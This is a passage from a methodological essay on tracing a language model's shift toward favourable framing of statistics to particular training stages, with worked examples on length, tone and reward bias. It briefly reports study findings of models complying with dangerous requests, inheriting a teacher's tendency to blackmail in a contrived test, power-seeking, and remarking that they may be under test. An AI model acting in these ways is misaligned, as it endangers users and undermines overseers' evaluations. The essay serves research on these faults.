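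The scores may also be unreliable. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of tasks at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. If later checkpoints used more of those tokens for reasoning, the cap would have left less of the final answer to score.

For a framing study, 76 items would be too few to place a moderate shift in one stage.

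### Why the stage does not identify the cause

The rater explanation predicts a curve that is flat through SFT and jumps during DPO, but several other things also change when DPO starts. The prompts and answers are different, and the prompts may include more medical questions or come from more anxious users. The answers may also follow a different format, such as a short summary followed by bullet points, that leaves room for only one of the two figures. The objective changes too, from imitating an answer to making one answer more likely relative to another.

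An investigator can separate the effect of the data from that of the objective by training a copy of the SFT checkpoint to imitate the preferred answers alone. If the framing shifts as much as it did under DPO, the wording of the preferred answers was enough to produce the shift without the contrast with the rejected answers.

Investigators can also trace a change to particular preference pairs. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied a fault in OLMo 2, which complied with dangerous requests when someone added harmless formatting instructions. They ranked the DPO pairs by how closely each one's effect on the model's internal activity matched the fault. Retraining without the top-ranked pairs reduced the fault by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. This is good evidence that the pairs caused the fault, but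 it doesn't show that whoever judged them wanted a model that complies with dangerous requests. Similarly, tracing a framing shift to DPO pairs wouldn't show that whoever judged them preferred the new framing. The investigator would still have to find out how else the answers differed, and who or what had judged them.

Forecasts from the preference data have a similar limit. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* predicted value changes during DPO from the data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes, but the method was probably just detecting the fall in refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* offers another way to forecast what preference training will change. An investigator could try it on frames before paying for a full training run, but would again need to check whether the forecast reflects framing or some other change.

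The cleanest public comparison of two checkpoints is between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) explain in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* that the 32B Think versions share the same base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, and that the only difference is about three more weeks of RLVR for Olmo 3.1. Any difference in framing between the two models would have to come from that extra RLVR.

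### Frames in the example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could fully explain a favourable framing shift without rater preferences. It trains the model to make every word of the example answers more likely, including wording that nobody chose on purpose.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show how easily this happens. Developers assemble SFT data from separate data sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one thing, but the model also learns each chunk's accidental patterns. In the Tülu 3 data, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding data set. The finished model sometimes writes code in response to non-programming questions that use elaborate vocabulary. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it, but they were enough to make it sometimes claim that Ai2 made other companies' models too. If so few examples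 can have this effect, a few hundred gently worded answers about illness might change how a model states survival rates.

Some research suggests that SFT settles a model's tendencies and later training changes them little. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT set the stances models took on value questions, and that preference training on widely used data sets barely changed them. The preferred and rejected answers in those data sets expressed similar values, so the comparisons provided little signal for changing the models' stances. When the researchers built preference data with a wider gap in values, preference training could override the stances set by SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT, and found very similar results on a range of safety tests.

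Neither study measured frames. But if ordinary preference pairs seldom contrast "90% survive" with "10% die", the *Value Drifts* result gives some reason to expect preference training to change the choice of frame little after SFT. An investigator who finds a large framing shift between a base model and a chat model should probably suspect SFT first.

### Older tastes passed on by a teacher model

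The source of the example answers also matters, because developers often have an existing chat model, called a teacher, write them for the new model to imitate. The teacher has usually been through preference training itself. If raters' preferences led the teacher to use the favourable frame, the new model can learn that frame by imitation before anyone has compared the new model's answers.

In that case a human preference would have started the shift, but it would have come from a different group of raters, perhaps at another company, judging another model some years earlier. A study that attributed the shift to the new model's raters would misidentify both the people and the training stage. Even a developer that uses only its own models can pass on earlier raters' preferences this way. Reflection, an AI company, states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it often took SFT answers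 from its own older checkpoints.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* tested how traits pass from teacher models to student models. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only whether the answers came from the original Olmo data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They measured how often each student doubted that the year was 2026 and how often it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both rates broadly followed the teacher's. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when users kept telling the model it was wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

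A student model can inherit some of its teacher's habits and not others, and nobody knows whether framing is one it inherits. Asking the teacher the same framing questions is a first check. If the teacher uses the favourable frame no more often than the student's base model did, it is an unlikely source of the shift.

A better test would use an open teacher such as Tülu 3, which has checkpoints from before and after its own preference training. Both checkpoints would answer the same prompts, and the investigator would train one copy of the base model on each set of answers. If only the copy trained on the later checkpoint's answers shifts towards the favourable frame, the teacher's preference training is responsible. The investigator would still need to check the teacher's data to find out whether human raters were behind that training.

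### Counting frames and matching them to outputs

Where the SFT data are public, the investigator can search them for statements that could have used either frame, such as survival, success or error rates, and compare the share that use the favourable one with the base model's rate on similar questions. If the base model uses the favourable frame 50% of the time and the examples use it 70% of the time, imitation should raise the model's rate towards 70%. If the examples use it only 45% of the time and the model's rate still rises to 65%, simple copying does not explain the increase.

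Murray and colleagues found that a model's habits follow such proportions. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with a phrase expressing hope that the answer is correct. Over 100,000 SFT examples show this pattern, and 93% of the relevant maths examples include the phrase. When the researchers retrained the model on different mixtures of examples with and without the phrase, its use of the phrase varied accordingly. The model never used the phrase when no example contained it.

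An overall count can miss a pattern that depends on the kind of question. The examples might use the survival rate for worried patients and the death rate for researchers, with each making up 50% of the total. If the framing test contains only patients' questions, the model will seem to have shifted towards survival rates for no reason. The count should therefore record the topic, the apparent user and the source data set for each example.

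TURF, a tool that Murray and colleagues built, automates part of this search:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. The tool sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.
2. Given an output that needs explaining, a language model picks out the features of the answer that make it unusual.
3. The tool finds the 1,000 training descriptions closest to such a feature and counts which kinds of prompt they came from.
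4. The likely trigger is the feature of the new prompt whose group has the highest count.

For unwanted code, the trigger was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. For framing, the feature might be "states the survival rate but not the death rate", and the trigger might be "the user is about to have surgery". The tool doesn't adjust its counts for how common each kind of prompt is in the whole data set, so a kind could come first just because it is very common. The investigator should compare each count with the number expected by chance.

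### Retraining with the frames removed or rewritten

A match between data and output is only a correlation. To show that the examples caused the shift, the investigator has to change them and train again. Murray and colleagues did this to study a model's tendency to reject true statements. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to deny true claims as well, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that accept true claims.

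Other researchers have had much less success with removing training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 SFT examples. They studied seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to find the examples most responsible, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. This rarely worked better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only refusals fell clearly. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model used it.

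Rosser and Lee's methods can work when the cause is narrow. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which made a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless ones. An AI judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the misbehaviour. Everyday habits such as presenting both sides seem to be different. A model they trained only on coding problems also learned this habit, although coding problems give little occasion for it. They suspect that the partly trained model had already learned a general assistant manner, and that almost any chat-style training brings it out.

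This adds another rival explanation, that SFT causes a framing shift even when the examples contain no frames. The investigator can test it by training a copy of the base model on examples that never mention survival, success or failure rates. If the favourable frame still becomes more common, the frames in the rest of the data were not necessary for the shift.

SFT may therefore still be the cause of a behaviour that persists after the suspected examples are removed. One of the Google DeepMind experiments on teachers also shows this. Of its 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. The student doubted the year when it was trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the two sources were swapped. Yet dropping those prompts from the Gemini set had almost no effect, perhaps because Gemini's other answers carried milder signs of the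 same habit.

For framing, this suggests rewriting the examples rather than deleting them. The investigator could make two versions of the SFT data, one with every suitable statement in the favourable frame and one with them all in the unfavourable frame, then train a model on each. If the two models differ, the frames in the examples matter. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from all their examples and the model still used bold just as often. Google DeepMind's swaps worked, but they replaced whole answers rather than changing a single feature.

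Rosser and Lee used 1% of the SFT data and trained only a small set of added weights, so editing the data might work better with full training. Their starting model had also already been trained on examples from Tülu 3. When they repeated two of the removal tests on a checkpoint from before that exposure, filtering worked somewhat better.

### How later training changes habits from SFT

A habit that begins in SFT changes in strength during later training. Murray and colleagues followed several accidental habits through Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, including a tendency to answer very briefly in Malay. Some grew and others shrank, but they generally did not disappear. Another habit, pretending to run Python software that the model did not have, persisted even through RLVR on maths problems, where it made answers less accurate. The researchers could not find a simple rule to predict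 the changes, but suggested that the DPO comparisons might explain some of them.

For the rater explanation, this means that a rise during DPO or RLVR may be an SFT habit growing stronger, and that a habit's strength after SFT is not enough to predict how it will change later.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* proposes a rule that adds the missing ingredient, the reward. It concerns GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let π be the share of answers that show some behaviour and Ā their average advantage. One batch of training then strengthens the behaviour by:

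Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here θ is the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour grows only if it is both present and rewarded.

Now suppose that answers with the behaviour earn g standard deviations more than the others. Advantages in a group average zero, so those answers have an average advantage of (1 − π)g and the others have −πg. The formula then strengthens the behaviour by κηgπ(1 − π) and weakens the alternatives by the same amount. The log-odds of the behaviour, written L, change by the sum of the two:

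dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

The behaviour spreads if g is positive, declines if g is negative, and stays at its SFT level if g is near zero.

Suppose favourably framed answers have the same small reward advantage in two models, but after SFT one model uses the frame in 50% of answers and the other in 10%. Initially, the log-odds of the frame rise 2.8 times as fast in the first model (0.25 against 0.09), and its share of favourable frames rises nearly eight times as fast. So two developers with identical raters could see very different framing shifts because their SFT data differed. In the idealised formula in the first section, the shift also depends on the starting share, but optimisation multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever that share is. In Beam's equation, the odds of a rare behaviour grow proportionally more slowly, because the model seldom produces it.

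Reflection fitted κη on a single run and tested the approach on 318 post-training runs, but that test concerned reward rather than the frequency of behaviours. A companion equation predicts that reward rises in proportion to how much it varies within each group. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. For behaviours, Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This is encouraging, but predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting its size, and none of the behaviours the paper names is a choice between equivalent frames.

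An investigator with access to the reward function could still use the method. They would sample a few dozen groups of answers to framing questions from the SFT checkpoint and score them with the reward function. If favourably framed answers score no higher, the equation predicts no framing shift from that reward. If they score higher, the investigator can't tell why from g alone, because g is a raw difference that includes the effect of anything that accompanies the frame, such as length or a warmer tone.

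### RLVR as a negative control

A negative control is a condition without the suspected cause, so any effect there must have come from something else. RLVR can serve as one because a program scores the answers instead of a human rater. A framing shift during this stage therefore cannot come directly from human ratings.

Behaviours that no program rewards can change a good deal during RLVR. The power-seeking rate in the Olmo 3 study fell from 38% after DPO to 12% at the end of RLVR. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that verbalised evaluation awareness, in which a model remarks that it may be in a test, rose substantially during SFT, collapsed during DPO and rose again during RLVR. If framing behaves like either of these, it could shift by many points with no rater involved.

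The control rules out only a direct effect, because RLVR may amplify a framing shift that raters caused earlier. Suppose preference training raises the favourable frame's share from 50% to 60%, and RLVR then sharpens all the model's choices by squaring their odds. The odds of the favourable frame go from 1.5 to 2.25, and its share rises to 69%. Without preference training, the share would have stayed at 50%, since squaring even odds changes nothing. The nine-point rise during RLVR therefore depends on the raters, even though that stage uses none. Running the same RLVR directly on the SFT checkpoint would show how much of the rise depends on preference training.

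The investigator must also check that the stage contains only what its name suggests. Ai2's model card lists general chat queries among the data for its RLVR stage. A program can't check an open-ended chat answer the way it checks a sum, so the investigator needs to find out what scored those answers. If it was a reward model or an AI judge, the investigator needs to leave that part of the training out of the control.

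Olmo 3's RL-Zero models offer a stricter control because they go straight from the base model to RLVR, skipping SFT and DPO. But they may still have inherited preferences from earlier models. As Rosser and Lee point out, Olmo 3's base training ends with a stage that includes instruction data and material from Tülu 3, and a preference-trained model may have written some of the answers in that data.

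Finding no change in framing during RLVR is weaker evidence than finding a shift. Maths and coding problems rarely require the model to state a survival rate, so RLVR may not change framing because it gives the model no practice at it. A framing shift that appears during DPO and stops when RLVR begins is therefore consistent with the rater explanation, but equally consistent with preference data that reward longer or warmer answers.

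## Testing whether longer answers explain the shift

If training rewards longer answers, the favourable frame can become more common even if no rater cares about frames, partly because longer answers have more room for reassurance and context. A ten-word answer to the question about surgery might give only the death rate, whereas a 150-word answer can add the survival rate, how surgeons reduce the risk and how long recovery takes.

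Rewarding length can also favour a frame that merely tends to appear in long answers. In the first section's worked example, rewarding length produced exactly the same shift as rewarding the frame.

### Evidence that people and reward models reward length

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI models trained on human comparisons of summaries learned to write longer summaries. With length controlled for, people preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than without the control. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate examples.

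In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. They tested this on three data sets and had AI judges compare the resulting answers with the SFT model's. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

| Data set | Usual reward model | Reward for length alone | Longest of eight SFT answers |
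|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human ratings) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (upvotes) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (synthetic preferences) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward for length alone reproduced nearly all the gains of RLHF. The AI judges' own preference for long answers, if they had one, can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the model trained for length wrote answers averaging 118 tokens, and these did better than the longest of eight SFT answers, which averaged 141. The reward for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers, and it might also change the framing among answers of the same length.

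The best recent evidence on human raters comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). They analysed PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and estimated the separate association of twelve features with the ratings. Length had the strongest association, with an increase of one standard deviation corresponding to 5.56 more points. The next strongest was relevance to the prompt, at 3.69 points.

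These data are observational and come from late-2023 models with capped answer lengths. People may have rated longer answers highly because of useful content that none of the twelve features captured. When they compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the figure for length was only 1.84 points.

Other data suggest a weaker preference for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. In the WebGPT data, always picking the longer answer would have matched the human choice 55.7% of the time. But even a weak preference could still matter, because optimisation can turn it into a large shift.

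Longer answers also tend to be preferred in medicine, where survival rates are most likely to appear. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, although longer answers were not necessarily safer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in one data set and up to 3 places in another made up of conversations.

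However, not all reward models favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first when the correct answer was about 170 words long and then when it was padded to about 480. An older model did better with the padded answer, but several newer ones did worse. Those newer models' developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

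An investigator needs to measure how answer length affects the particular reward model's scores. If the model penalises length and favourably framed answers tend to be longer, length works against a favourable shift and cannot explain one.

### A worked example

The simplest test is to stratify the answers by length and compare checkpoints within each group. For example, if 70% of long answers and 40% of short answers use the favourable frame at both checkpoints, but the later checkpoint writes a larger share of long answers, the overall rate of favourable framing will rise even though neither group's rate has changed.

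| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are long | 20% | 80% |
| Favourable frame among long answers | 70% | 70% |
| Favourable frame among short answers | 40% | 40% |
| Favourable frame overall | 46% | 64% |

The earlier rate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%, and the later one is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. The overall rate rises by 18 points even though the rate for answers of a given length does not change.

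When the rates within groups also change, the investigator can split the total into two parts:

part due to length = change in the share of long answers × (long rate − short rate)

Each rate here is averaged over the two checkpoints, and the remainder is the change at fixed length. If the later rates had been 75% and 45%, the overall rate would have risen by 23 points, with 18 due to length and 5 due to the change at fixed length.

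In theory, this test separates a reward for length from a reward for the frame. Under the idealised formula in the first section, training preserves the relative proportions of answers with equal rewards. If reward depends only on length, the share of answers with the favourable frame therefore stays the same at each length. Real training may not follow the formula exactly, as the WebGPT result suggests.

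Stratifying also assumes narrow groups. If "long" means anything over 150 tokens, the long answers might grow from 160 to 300 tokens between checkpoints, and a change caused by length would look like a change at fixed length. Singhal and colleagues used groups 20 tokens wide when they applied this method to reward. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward occurred within groups, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

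Stratifying by length also requires the checkpoints to produce some answers of similar length, because without that overlap it can't separate length from framing. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so Singhal and colleagues added a version of training that kept the model closer to its starting point.

Finally, answers should be compared only with other answers to the same question. Questions about complicated operations may draw long answers and also have unusual survival rates, so pooling them with simpler questions would mix the effect of the question with the effect of length.

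### Other ways to hold length fixed

Stratifying applies to the answers of the two checkpoints. To find out what raters preferred, an investigator can instead fit a regression to their choices:

log-odds of choosing answer A over B = a × frame difference + b × length difference

The frame difference is 1 if only A uses the favourable frame, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. *a* is the estimated preference for the favourable frame when both answers are the same length.

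*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made this approach popular. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the length-controlled version predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. Controlling for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that a current version for another benchmark, Arena-Hard, adds relative length to a Bradley–Terry model.

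A regression misestimates the effect of framing if it assumes the wrong relationship between length and preference. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. Suppose going from 50 to 150 tokens adds 0.4 to the reward, and further length adds nothing. If most comparisons involve longer answers, a straight line might put the effect at only 0.1 per 100 tokens. When 150-token answers that give the survival rate beat 50-token answers that give the death rate, the regression would attribute the remaining 0.3 to the frame. This would imply that raters choose the favourable frame 57% of the time at equal length, even though they are indifferent to it.

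Estimating the shift at equal length can also require extrapolation if few of the compared answers are equally long. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers removed a direction linked to empathy from a Gemma model's internal activity, which almost always shortened its answers. They note that their estimate for no change in length was partly an extrapolation, and the adjustment made it less precise. The same problem arises if one checkpoint almost always writes longer answers than the other.

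Another option is to ask both checkpoints for answers of a fixed length. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used this method after a training stage made answers about ten times shorter and changed how often they included certain disclosures. The researchers asked for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared answers by requested rather than actual length. They did not cut answers off at a token limit because that could have removed a disclosure at the end. Differences in requested length reproduced most of the gap in disclosures. The researchers concluded that length was enough to produce most of the gap, but did not conclude that the training had produced it through length.

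This method assumes that asking for a certain length changes little besides length, which is doubtful. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that, on problems where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, asking for brief answers could reverse the ranking. With frames, a 15-word limit may leave room for only one figure, so the test would measure which figure a model keeps when it can't give both. Testing several lengths, including those each checkpoint normally writes, would show whether the result depends on the limit.

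The investigator can also train a reward model on preference pairs balanced for length. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for each difference in length, the preferred answer was the shorter one as often as the longer one. The table shows how this affected reward models' accuracy in predicting preferences and the correlation between length and reward.

| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
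|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but left a reward model little better than chance. If such a model gave both frames the same score, the result would be weak evidence about the raters, because the model had learned almost nothing about their preferences. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the preference for length.

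Using only pairs of equal length avoids some of these problems, but raters may then be choosing between different content as well as different frames. If the answer with the survival rate includes 60 words on recovery, an equally long answer with the death rate must include 60 words on something else, perhaps complications. Counterfactual rewrites, which the next section covers, can keep the rest of the content the same.

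### When adjusting for length misleads

All these methods can give wrong results if training affects answer length. Length may then be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study. A similar error occurs if the framing affects length.

Suppose raters care only about the frame, and answers that open with the survival rate tend to continue with recovery times, which makes them longer. At both checkpoints, 80% of favourable answers are long, compared with 20% of unfavourable ones. Training raises the share of favourable answers from 50% to 75%.

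| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable frame overall | 50% | 75% |
| Share of answers that are long | 50% | 65% |
| Favourable frame among long answers | 80% | 92% |
| Favourable frame among short answers | 20% | 43% |

The formula for splitting the shift attributes about 8 of the 25 points to length, although length earned no reward. Comparing odds works better in this case. The odds of the favourable frame rise from 4 to 12 among long answers and from 0.25 to 0.75 among short ones. They triple in both groups, as they do overall, so the result adjusted for length recovers the whole effect of rewarding the frame. In the earlier example, where only length changed, the odds within each group stayed the same. Odds at fixed length are therefore worth reporting alongside percentage points.

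Using odds doesn't help if training lengthens answers for an unrelated reason. At the earlier checkpoint in the first table, 46% of all answers use the favourable frame. If training adds a list of sources to every answer and changes nothing else, all the answers might become long. The favourable rate among long answers would then fall from 70% to 46%. A study stratified by length would report a large unfavourable shift, even though no answer had changed its frame.

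The researchers who studied the Korean model abandoned a statistical adjustment for length because it adjusted away too much, and assigned lengths instead. This avoids grouping answers by their natural length, which training has changed. However, it only tests whether the checkpoints use different frames when asked for the same length, and doesn't explain why one of them normally writes more.

### What happened when researchers penalised length

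An investigator might hope to avoid these problems by penalising length during training and checking whether the framing shift disappears. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why the result could be hard to interpret. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described in the previous section, and subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

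reward = score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They trained four models at each of three values of λ, where 0 means no penalty. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, for which each model also had to output its confidence.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
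| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the models became overconfident and less accurate on open questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change rather than reinforcement learning in general. At λ = 8, the model's stated confidence also predicted less accurately which of its answers were right. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

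Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, and that hedging takes up words. Penalising length therefore further discourages hedging, so training pushes the model towards confidence. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, which supports part of this account.

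The experiment is stronger evidence that a length penalty has side effects than it is for this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly check whether confidence earned more reward under the penalty. They also used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 was wide, from 29% to 52%.

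Nobody has tested whether a length penalty changes framing, but it easily could. A model that used to give both the survival rate and the death rate might drop one to save words. Dropping the death rate would be a favourable shift caused by the penalty itself, while dropping the survival rate might hide a favourable shift caused by rater preferences.

### Why scores on a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

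Developers usually check a length correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by confirming that the corrected reward no longer rises with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test set can show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

The proof describes each answer by three numbers: its length, a second feature that should not affect the reward, and its true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three numbers are unrelated in the test set but may be correlated in the answers a model writes before training.

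With β measuring the strength of optimisation as before, removing length from the reward has these effects on the trained model:

change in the second feature = −β × Cov(length, second feature)

change in true quality = −β × Cov(length, true quality)

Both covariances come from the starting model's own answers. The proof uses four starting models that differ only in these covariances. The table gives the results for β = 1.

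| Starting model | Cov(length, second feature) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in second feature | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | just above 0 | −0.5 | just below 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correction works without side effects for A. For B it improves quality but also changes another feature, for C it changes that feature and slightly lowers quality, and for D it only lowers quality. (Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as a shift in bias.) But the test set, the reward and the correction are the same in all four cases, so every score calculated from them is the same. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set would not help tell the cases apart.

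For framing, the second feature is the favourable frame. Removing the reward for length makes the frame less common in a model whose long answers tend to use it, and more common in a model whose short answers tend to use it. Because a frame is a yes-or-no feature, the sizes of these shifts would differ from those in the proof, but their directions could still be opposite.

After a study corrects a reward model for length and confirms the correction on held-out comparisons, any remaining framing shift might come from a reward for confidence or warmth that became more important once length no longer counted, rather than from raters' taste in frames. To find out, the investigator has to train models with both the original and the corrected reward, or at least use each reward to pick the best of many sampled answers, and then compare the frames, length, confidence, agreement with the user and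 accuracy of the results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a comparison can distinguish the possible outcomes, but only for the features the investigator measures. They recommend using at least two different starting models.

When the test answers come from the starting model itself, another method takes less computation. An investigator who knows β can weight each answer by e^(βr), as in the covariance result, to estimate what training would do under each reward. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

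In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how much of each reward is due to length and subtracts it. When they pooled answers to different prompts, which is the usual check, the average size of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the correction failed among answers to the same prompt, where the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the models. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a study of framing should check its length correction separately for each question.

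## Telling framing apart from tone and politeness

Tone is the feeling or attitude that wording expresses, such as sympathy or enthusiasm. The frame is the choice between wordings that state the same fact. An answer can have either a warm tone or a favourable frame without the other. These four versions of one answer vary tone and frame separately.

| | Favourable frame | Unfavourable frame |
|---|---|---|
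| Plain tone | 90% of patients survive this operation. | 10% of patients die in this operation. |
| Warm tone | I know this is a lot to take in. 90% of patients survive this operation. | I know this is a lot to take in. 10% of patients die in this operation. |

The warm opening must not add a fact. "Your surgeons are excellent" would be friendly but would also give the patient a new reason for hope.

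Researchers use the word "framing" in several ways, so it helps to check what a study measured. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) distinguishes equivalency framing, which presents logically equivalent information differently, from emphasis framing, which stresses some facts over others. The rater explanation concerns equivalency framing. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) counts emotional wording as framing, but it is a change of tone by the definition above.

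### Why sentiment scores mix up the two

Framing and tone both affect a sentiment classifier's score. The word "die" lowers the score even when the writer's attitude is positive, and a polite phrase such as "great question" raises it whatever fact is being described.

Suppose the favourable frame adds 0.5 to an answer's sentiment score and a warm tone adds 0.4. If 20% of the earlier checkpoint's answers are warm and 70% of the later one's are, average sentiment rises by 0.2 with no change in framing. A 40-point rise in the percentage of favourably framed answers would have the same effect. The fall in sentiment variance after RLHF, described earlier, could likewise reflect a change in tone or in framing. Sympathy can also lower the score, since "I'm sorry, this must be frightening" is warm but contains negative words.

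Studies of sentiment scoring have run into this problem. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), on the Russo-Ukrainian war, notes that sentiment scores reflect both an outlet's stance and the content of its reports, so a score may be negative even when the outlet frames events favourably. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) found that language models labelled emotion slightly but consistently better when the prompt asked for emotional valence instead of "sentiment". A framing study should likewise ask which figure an answer gives, and measure tone separately.

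### How politeness can look like spin

A model trained to be polite can look as if it had learned spin, a habit of presenting facts in their best light. Sometimes only the tone has changed, and the change in sentiment score is mistaken for a framing shift. But politeness can also change the framing. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) measured how often people and language models, when giving opinions on someone's performance, softened a judgement with a negation such as "wasn't terrible". A polite model might similarly choose "90% survive" rather than "10% die" to spare a patient's feelings.

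A framing shift caused by raters rewarding politeness would be real. But if those raters had no preference between frames in equally polite answers, politeness would confound the narrow claim that raters prefer the favourable frame and mediate the looser claim that their preferences caused the shift, just as length does.

Comparing the four versions in pairs separates these possibilities. Suppose raters choose the warmer answer 70% of the time and don't care about frames. In ordinary preference data, the favourable answer might be warmer in 50% of comparisons, less warm in 10%, and equally warm in 40%. It would then win 0.5 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 58% of comparisons. When both answers have the same tone, it would win only 50%.

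An investigator should report the results for plain and warm answers separately. Raters might like the survival figure in a warm answer but find it evasive in a plain one, and an overall average would hide this.

### How RATE isolates one attribute

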